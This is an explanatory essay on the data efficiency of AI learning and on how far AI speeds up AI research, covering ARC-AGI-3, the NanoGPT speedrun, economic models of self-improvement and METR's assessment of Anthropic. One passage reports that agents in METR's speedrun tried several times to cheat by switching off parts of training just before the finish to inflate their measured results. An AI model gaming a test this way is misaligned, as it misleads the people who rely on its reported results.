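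He makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, he estimates that self-driving cars are trained on at least 1,000 times as much data. That is about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven 10 billion miles under its software, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that disputes most of the gap. At 30 miles an hour, those miles took about 3,600 times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake. For Waymo's 200 million driverless miles on public roads, the ratio is only about 70, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

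A common explanation for the difference is that a baby starts with the results of billions of years of training by evolution, while a network starts with random numbers. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. Its 3 billion letters carry about 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and objectives for learning within a lifetime. If so, evolution mainly provided a learning algorithm, which is what the critics say AI lacks.

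Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, grants in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that evolution may have equipped people well for vision, hearing and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He takes this as a sign that "people might have just better machine learning, period."

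Children also learn from far more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects his figures for how much the eye transmits and for the growth of text collections, and estimates that by age 12 the eyes have delivered about 15 times the information in a large 2026 collection. Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind grow up just as intelligent as sighted people, who get nearly all of their sensory data through vision. Blind children still learn about objects by handling them, so text alone might not be enough, but a huge volume of sensory data doesn't seem necessary.

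Brain size could explain a little more. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, and the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), compared with perhaps 5 to 10 trillion parameters in the largest models, on outsiders' guesses. But in the scaling law *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, model size and data reduce separate terms. Hoffmann and colleagues, who corrected Kaplan's rule, estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With the best split of compute, the size term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold before the loss returned to its old level. The data needed would fall by a factor of

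1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5,

which Patel rounds to 10. Training on the same text four times also works almost as well as having four times as much fresh text. If the two savings multiplied, they would come to 34-fold, against a gap of at least 50,000. The formula comes from models much smaller than a brain and measures loss on text, so it can't rule out that size matters more for other kinds of learning.

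### What the learner already knows

A more damaging objection is that the comparison is between an educated person and an untrained network. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes driving lessons as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pre-training. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game to hide the cues players normally rely on. For example, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks and added textures that obscured which surfaces and ladders a player could use. When they hid the main visual cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored almost at random. Most of these changes barely affected a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game, because it had never used the cues.

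A trained language model also starts with a lot of knowledge, and it can learn quickly from a prompt. It often picks up a new notation from one example, or uses unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. For an employer choosing between a person and a model, this is the fairer comparison, since both have finished their education. Patel replies that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, yet AI developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill. This spending suggests that prompts work well for small pieces of knowledge but less well for whole skills. It may also just be cheaper to train a common skill into the model once than to explain it in every session.

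In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes proposes a test with fixed data, in which an algorithm must learn to drive from 30 hours of lessons after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books. He writes that "there is no generic learning algorithm today that can do that", or somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did. The essayist gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. Nobody has run either test, and learning from two years of driving is much easier than learning from 30 hours.

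### Learning from imagined experience

EfficientZero V2 descends from MuZero and keeps relearning from old experience as its learned model improves. After the equivalent of two hours' play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was 1.29 times the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 15 of them. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000.

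Another program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It practised inside a video model it had learned from the recordings. Earlier methods that imitated human play did worse despite using 100 times as much data.

Language models have no comparable stage of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards runs the real check each time, which is easy for mathematics and code but not for running a business or treating a patient. LeCun argued in 2022 for machines that plan with a learned world model. Byrnes also thinks the brain learns through a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet discovered. He lists other differences between brains and language models, including that brains keep learning and that the circuits of the cortex bear little resemblance to a transformer's layers.

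*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* agrees that world models are a missing piece but expects familiar methods to supply them, using much more computation for each real experience. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count too. AlphaZero trained on some 40 million games against itself, and he thinks that number would still matter even if all but 100 had taken place "in its head". A person rehearsing a chess game takes in nothing new during that time, so rehearsal also uses up part of a human lifetime.

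The two sides therefore expect training AGI to take very different amounts of compute. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics chip could train a human-level AGI from scratch, mostly because of his views on how much computation the brain does. The essay puts the requirement at least 1,000 times higher. Evidence for Byrnes's view would be a small system that learned many unrelated skills from little experience, while it would count against him if world models kept improving only as developers used more compute on them.

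### Why a released model stops learning

A language model's lasting knowledge is in its parameters, which developers normally fix before release. Information the model picks up during a conversation exists only in the text and the keys and values stored for that text. The next conversation starts from the same parameters, without that information unless a program has saved notes.

Updating the parameters after every conversation is technically possible, but new training can damage old abilities. Damani and colleagues suspected this when training on 500 written examples made their model less accurate on other subjects. A developer would also need to judge which users' corrections were right, keep one customer's private information from another, and test a model that kept changing.

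Patel shows why this matters with the example of a biologist who decides whether dots on slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this response misses why human workers are valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved. A new employee learns such tasks from a few corrections.

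Sutskever goes further and hopes to build a system that learns on the job. He describes a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that human data can't take a system far beyond what people know. They proposed that agents learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the results of their actions. Reasoning models already do this in a limited way, but each stream of experience usually covers only one problem, and the models stop learning at release.

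In 2025 and 2026, some researchers tried changing a model's parameters while it is in use. Tandon and colleagues (2025) trained a model so that small updates made as it reads have an effect similar to attention. Behrouz and colleagues (2025) designed an optimiser that keeps several memories, which change at different speeds, but it requires more memory and compute per step. A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replied that the ingredients seem to exist, but no language model in use relies on anything like them.

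The other approach leaves the parameters unchanged and manages the text better. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar puzzle games. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. A summary can carry lessons through one long task, but it is much less clear whether it can hold what an employee learns in a year. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

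### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies because more data and compute reliably improved pre-training, while research might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He says the field is now returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

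His main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. He suggests this is why a model can do well on hard tests and still bring back an old bug while fixing another.

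He expects better value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it is finished, to make reinforcement learning more efficient. He doesn't think they are the fundamental missing piece, because a model could learn the same things without them, only more slowly. He says he has ideas about what that piece is but won't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't assess them. His doubts about scale are easier to test, and would look wrong if a developer scaled up current methods a hundredfold and the resulting model handled unfamiliar work as reliably as a person.

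Like Millidge, Patel infers this weakness from what companies buy. If models were about to learn on the job, he argues, companies would have little reason to pay for practice environments that teach them to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. His case would weaken if companies cut that spending while their models kept getting better at unfamiliar jobs.

### What ARC-AGI-3 shows about learning

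Those who think present methods are enough can point to tests that models were supposed to fail. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The score reflects how many actions a player needs compared with the number people need, which makes it a fairly direct test of sample efficiency within a task.

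| Model | How the test software handled memory | Held-back games | Public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release, March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | – | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard: the model chooses notes to keep | 62.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider's: hidden reasoning kept, history condensed | 99.9% | – |

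TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes two versions of the test. On the standard version, the increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features and its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the standard version. But those features only help the model keep track of its own work, much as people remember what they have tried.

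ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. With the provider's memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who describes a step change in "how efficiently it learns". Astra also wrote its own compact notation for the rules of each game and used it to plan. This is some evidence against the idea that a system needs a separately designed world model, at least where a few lines of symbols can describe the world.

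ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. High scores on such tests can also come from specialised designs. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test. Its designers built in the puzzles' two-dimensional layout and trained it on altered copies of the examples, which took about four hours on one chip. Astra is a general model, so this objection applies less directly. But Sutskever suspects that developers often design training tasks with benchmarks in mind, and they can train on similar games even when the scored ones are private.

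It is also unclear whether Astra counts as a success for present methods. ARC Prize's analysis covers how the model plays but not how OpenAI trained it. If OpenAI changed the learning algorithm significantly, the result would fit Sutskever's prediction instead. It can also be hard to tell a new algorithm from a well-executed old one. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* quotes an interview in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would probably have given interesting results even on GPT-3 if someone had scaled it up and got the details right.

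The case for present methods would be weaker if models scored near zero on every new kind of test and improved only after developers trained them on similar tasks. Models did score near zero on ARC-AGI-3 at first. A fairer test of learning on the job would put a model and a new employee in the same unfamiliar role for several months, give them the same feedback, and compare how much each improved.

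### One training run, many uses

Inefficient learning may not matter much commercially, because a developer pays for training once and then copies the result. Patel makes this argument even though he stresses the gap more than most. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a model can be, because its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a skill cost $1 billion and people used it a billion times, the training would add $1 to each use.

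The same arithmetic explains the macrophage problem. If teaching a model to read one laboratory's slides cost $100,000 and the laboratory used the skill 1,000 times, the training would add $100 to the cost of each use, and a person might be cheaper. So the argument works for common tasks, but it covers less of a job the more that job consists of tasks few other people do. Patel thinks such tasks make up a large share of the work, even in software engineering, and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

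*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects rapid automation even if models remain 100 times less data-efficient than people. People would keep an advantage only in work that cost more to automate than their wages and changed faster than developers could retrain a model or teach it through a prompt. If the cost of adapting a model to one workplace fell steadily, less work would meet both conditions. Patel's view of jobs would be more plausible if that cost stayed high while models improved at all common tasks.

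### Whether present methods could find the missing one

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson agrees with the critics that today's algorithms would need enormous amounts of data to learn every job, but replies that "the plan isn't to use today's AI algorithms". Developers would first automate AI research, where they can observe every step of the work. The automated researchers would then look for the new algorithm that AGI would still need, one that learns as efficiently as a person, so people might not have to invent it.

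Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The transformer was first used for text and is now also used for images, sound and robotics. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to understand string theory. An efficient algorithm could learn an occupation from recordings of 1,000 people doing the work for four months, which would supply more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such data, though he expects competition to push most of them to do so.

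Davidson expects a lack of data to slow the process. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written articles, discussions and programs. A technique that an AI system had just invented would have no such literature, so the system might be worse at using its own discovery than older methods. It could write practice material for itself, but this would take resources. Data better than the best human work would also be harder to make, because experts could not supply it. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time needed.

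Patel finds the plan "super implausible", because systems that lack a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for most of a century. Davidson would reply that such systems could make up for this weakness with speed, knowledge and numbers. He is less confident about the first step. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay its automation. His claim about transfer could be tested earlier. He proposes developing learning methods on one set of computer tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and trying them on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software. If methods that learned efficiently on the first set repeatedly failed on the second, there would be little reason to expect them to work in a hospital.

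## How new algorithms are found, and how far AI speeds this up

Tom Davidson's plan is to have automated researchers find the algorithm that AGI still needs. Millions of them would help enormously if a shortage of researchers is what limits the search today, but much less if the limit is a shortage of chips for testing ideas.

### From an idea to a training run

A new method often starts as a guess about why training is slow or unstable. A researcher adds the change to an existing program, trains a small model with and without it, and compares the results. Changes that improve the small model are tested on larger ones, and the few that still help are used in the next big training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar process at OpenAI, including work on the systems that run the experiments and a search for bugs and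 safety problems. A problem at any stage can delay the others.

Most ideas for new algorithms fail. Two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun contest told METR in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

Confirming that a new idea works takes compute, because two runs of the same program end with slightly different results. Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1%, and a researcher wants to confirm that a change improves results by 1%. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*)%. For the improvement to be twice the standard error, *n* must be 8, for a total of 16 runs. Confirming an improvement of 0.5% would take 64 runs.

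The larger tests are fewer but use far more compute. A laboratory might try 100 ideas at 10^19 operations each, then repeat the best ten at 10^21 each and the best one at 10^23. The last test would use 90% of the compute. The laboratory could skip it, but small runs can miss a method whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations that went into two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among those that took substantial compute, the amount needed doubled every year. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could still have developed about half of the 36. Barnett's count weights minor and major innovations equally, so the half that needed little compute may account for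 much less than half of the gains.

### A model of research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight other economists published in September 2026, starts from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Written for AI software, it is

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β).

*A* is the level of software, so a laboratory that needs half as much training compute for the same result has doubled *A*. *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate,

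*g* = θ · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

so if research effort stays the same and β is positive, progress slows down as software improves.

As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI systems did all of it, *R* could grow along with *A* even on a fixed stock of chips, because a model that takes half as much compute to run can run in twice as many copies. Setting *R* = *cA*, where *c* is a constant, gives

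*g* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(λ−β).

The growth rate now rises with *A* if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* is less than 1, ideas get harder to find too quickly for the growing number of researchers to compensate, and progress slows down.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months and λ is 0.5. If β is 0.4, *r* is 1.25 and the tenth doubling takes 3.2 months. The doubling times keep shrinking by the same factor, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within seven and a half years and must stop being accurate before then. If β is 0.6, *r* is 0.83 and the tenth doubling takes 11.2 months.

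Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, in terms of the percentage by which the pace of improvement, d*A*/d*t*, rises when *A* rises by 1%. The direct effect is 1 − β. There is also an indirect effect, because better software makes AI systems more capable and more capable systems do more research. Its size is the product of those two responses. Progress accelerates without extra chips or people if the direct and indirect effects add up to more than 1. When research effort is proportional to *A*, the indirect effect equals λ, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

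### What the past suggests about *r*

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates for years, then λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of software. So *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that language-model software doubles in efficiency about every six months. They chose the midpoint between Ho and Besiroglu's eight months for training efficiency and the roughly four months it takes for the price of running a model to halve. The price figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware. They judge that the number of researchers has grown more slowly than software efficiency, so *r* is probably above 1. In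 a later paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, which covers everything from a rapid slowdown to a rapid acceleration. An earlier study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated *r* at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish.

Any uncertainty about the rate of software progress makes *r* uncertain too. If research effort doubled every year, Ho and Besiroglu's rate of 2.8-fold a year would imply an *r* of 1.5, Ho's later guess of tenfold would imply 3.3, and the 1.12-fold rate that follows from Whitfill's correction would imply 0.16.

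Counting researchers also leaves out the chips they used for experiments, which grew many times more numerous over the same years. If those chips produced part of the progress, adding researchers alone would achieve less than these values of *r* suggest. And if much of the historical gain depended on larger and larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, laboratories could not repeat that part with a fixed number of chips.

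### Whether chips would hold research back

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. For researchers *L* and research compute *K*, with equal weights, a standard formula for research output is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The table shows how output changes when a laboratory starts with *L* and *K* both at 1 and multiplies its researchers but gets no more chips.

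| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of automated researchers could at most double output, because the laboratory would lack the capacity to test all their ideas.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which would mean that researchers could easily substitute for chips. For a second estimate, they assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the best models, which keep growing, so the same chips can run fewer experiments each year. This gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean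 that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips. Data from four companies over ten years isn't enough to choose between the two estimates.

Eth and Davidson think a fixed stock of chips would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily stop it. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could run more and more of them. They make a similar argument about the months it takes to train each new generation of models, since more efficient training would also take less time. Their argument works well if researchers can learn what they need from models of constant ability, which take less compute to train every year. But it is weaker if each new idea needs a test on the largest model anyone can train, because the laboratory then uses all the compute it saves to train a more powerful test model.

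Barnett's list partly supports each side, since many innovations required little compute but the requirements of the others were rising. Data from inside companies don't yet separate the effects of the two inputs either. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but Help Net Security reports that the rise coincided with increases in both coding-agent use and available compute.

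*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other inputs that could run short, including data, compute to run the automated researchers, and human judgement about which experiments are worth doing. It also gives a rough estimate of how close AI progress was to accelerating on its own in September 2026. That would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of their own gains, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, that compounds to about a 3.3-fold annual gain, compared with the roughly 7-fold gain required. They add that the return per point has been rising lately, and that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

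### Algorithms found by machine

Researchers can also automate part of the search. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) does this for the update rule, the part of a reinforcement learning algorithm that made Q-learning and SARSA choose different paths beside the cliff. People wrote the update rules for both of those algorithms, but the new system, DiscoRL, uses a second neural network instead. This network takes the agent's actions and the resulting rewards as input, and outputs targets that the agent uses to adjust its policy and predictions.

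Many agents learn to play games under the current learning rule, which the second network defines. The system then calculates how a small change to that network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts the network to increase them.

A learning rule found by a search on 57 Atari games outscored every published rule it was compared with on those games, including MuZero's. It also did well in environments that weren't used in the search, and a version found on a wider set of environments did better still. Finding the best Atari rule reportedly took about as much experience as three ordinary experiments on the 57 games, which is probably less than people used to develop the rules it beat.

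DiscoRL shows that a machine can find a better learning algorithm, meaning one that learns more from the same kind of experience. People still decided what the second network could see and the form of its output, and they supplied games whose scores provide a quick measure of success. Nobody has shown that the same approach would find a better way to pre-train a language model, where testing a rule properly might take a very expensive training run.

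AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to improve programs. A user supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. The model proposes changes, and the system runs and scores each new version, then puts the best ones in the model's prompt as examples for the next round. One method it found multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dates from 1969.

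Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on its own training software. It made one important calculation 23% faster on average, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. It also found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Both savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but 1% is tiny compared with overall software progress, which most estimates put at severalfold a year. The faster calculation is also an engineering gain that doesn't change the learning algorithm.

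### What agents achieved on the speedrun

AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL each work inside a search procedure that people designed. METR instead asked general AI agents to improve the NanoGPT speedrun in any way they liked, and compared the cost with that of human work.

METR used its two interviews and estimates by Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, to calculate that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% cut in training time, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. It also values all the human work on the contest at around $250,000. At $2,500 per 1% cut, that would have paid for only about a 2.7-fold speed-up, but the contestants achieved a 33-fold speed-up. If both estimates are right, the early improvements were much cheaper than the recent ones, as the research model predicts when β is positive.

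METR then defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $1,000 and nothing after that, while a person would need $2,500 to match it. The agent achieves more at any budget from $1,000 up to $2,500, and the person achieves more above that, so the agent's horizon is $2,500.

Six models took part, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. They started from a March 2026 record, set after contestants had already found the easy improvements. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on compute and the cost of operating the model. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%.

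The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the contest. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and considered most of the others adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the measured result but would have been useless in practice.

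The Decoder notes that METR tested none of the models released in the summer of 2026. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers some of them on a different task. The company, which sells computing and training services, had 18 models work on the contest's separate optimiser track and measured how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each one closed.

| Model | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Agent time |
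|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 had more time than the others, but its result after the first 24 hours was already slightly better than Opus 4.8's after three days. So METR's horizons probably understate what newer agents could do. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because METR's agents had to improve on a record and Prime Intellect's had to catch up with one. None of the 18 passed the human record.

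### People and agents together

Researchers mostly use agents as assistants, and a test of agents working alone doesn't measure how much they help in that role. METR expected a person who uses agents wisely to beat either a person or an agent working alone, but it had earlier found cases where people with AI did worse than people without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment prevented the better engineers from picking the better model, which is an advantage over surveys. But nobody worked without AI, so the experiment measures only how much better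 one assistant was than the other, on a single task that a program could score.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher achieves (Kwa, 2026). For instance, if output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double the output. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if models write longer programs than people do for the same purpose. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

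AI agents do worst on work that can't be scored automatically. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers from Princeton and elsewhere had agents try to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts.

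The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they gave up their most ambitious aims, and neither changed its approach much afterwards. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When their own reviews exposed a weakness, they added a caveat and carried on. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the attempts, may have preferred their own approach. Still, these failures were in choosing what to try next, the part of research that the speedrun tests least.

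*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a similar finding from November 2026. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This matters for the research model because λ and *r* treat research effort as one quantity. If agents increase the number of experiments but people still choose among them, a shortage of people who choose well may limit progress long before ideas or chips do.

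### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how far AI speeds up a whole laboratory comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw unreleased models' test scores, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

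Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

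METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2.

The gain in software may be larger than the gain in the index, because the index also rises when a developer uses more training compute. If compute had supplied half of the old pace and still supplied the same amount, software's contribution would have grown 2.8-fold, from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old pace. The half is an assumption, since METR doesn't publish such a split, but a steady contribution from compute of any size would make the gain in software larger than the gain in the index.

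The figure of 1.9 depends heavily on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. That could mean the rest of the industry has sped up less than Anthropic. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates such narrow abilities from the broad ones that most work requires, and shows how progress in narrow abilities could accelerate without similar progress in broad ones.

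Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The research model allows for such a gap, since if λ is 0.5, a 12-fold increase in effective research effort would speed up progress by a factor of only 3.5.

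METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This bears directly on the dispute over compute, but METR isn't confident about it, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment from the laboratories it evaluates, although they give it access to their models.

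A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the acceleration was visible earlier. METR thinks Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### OpenAI's own figures

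OpenAI published its latest measurements, all self-reported, on 18 November 2026. Its *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers learned to give agents only the tasks they do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved, but if researchers gave them harder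 tasks as they got better, the figures would understate the improvement.

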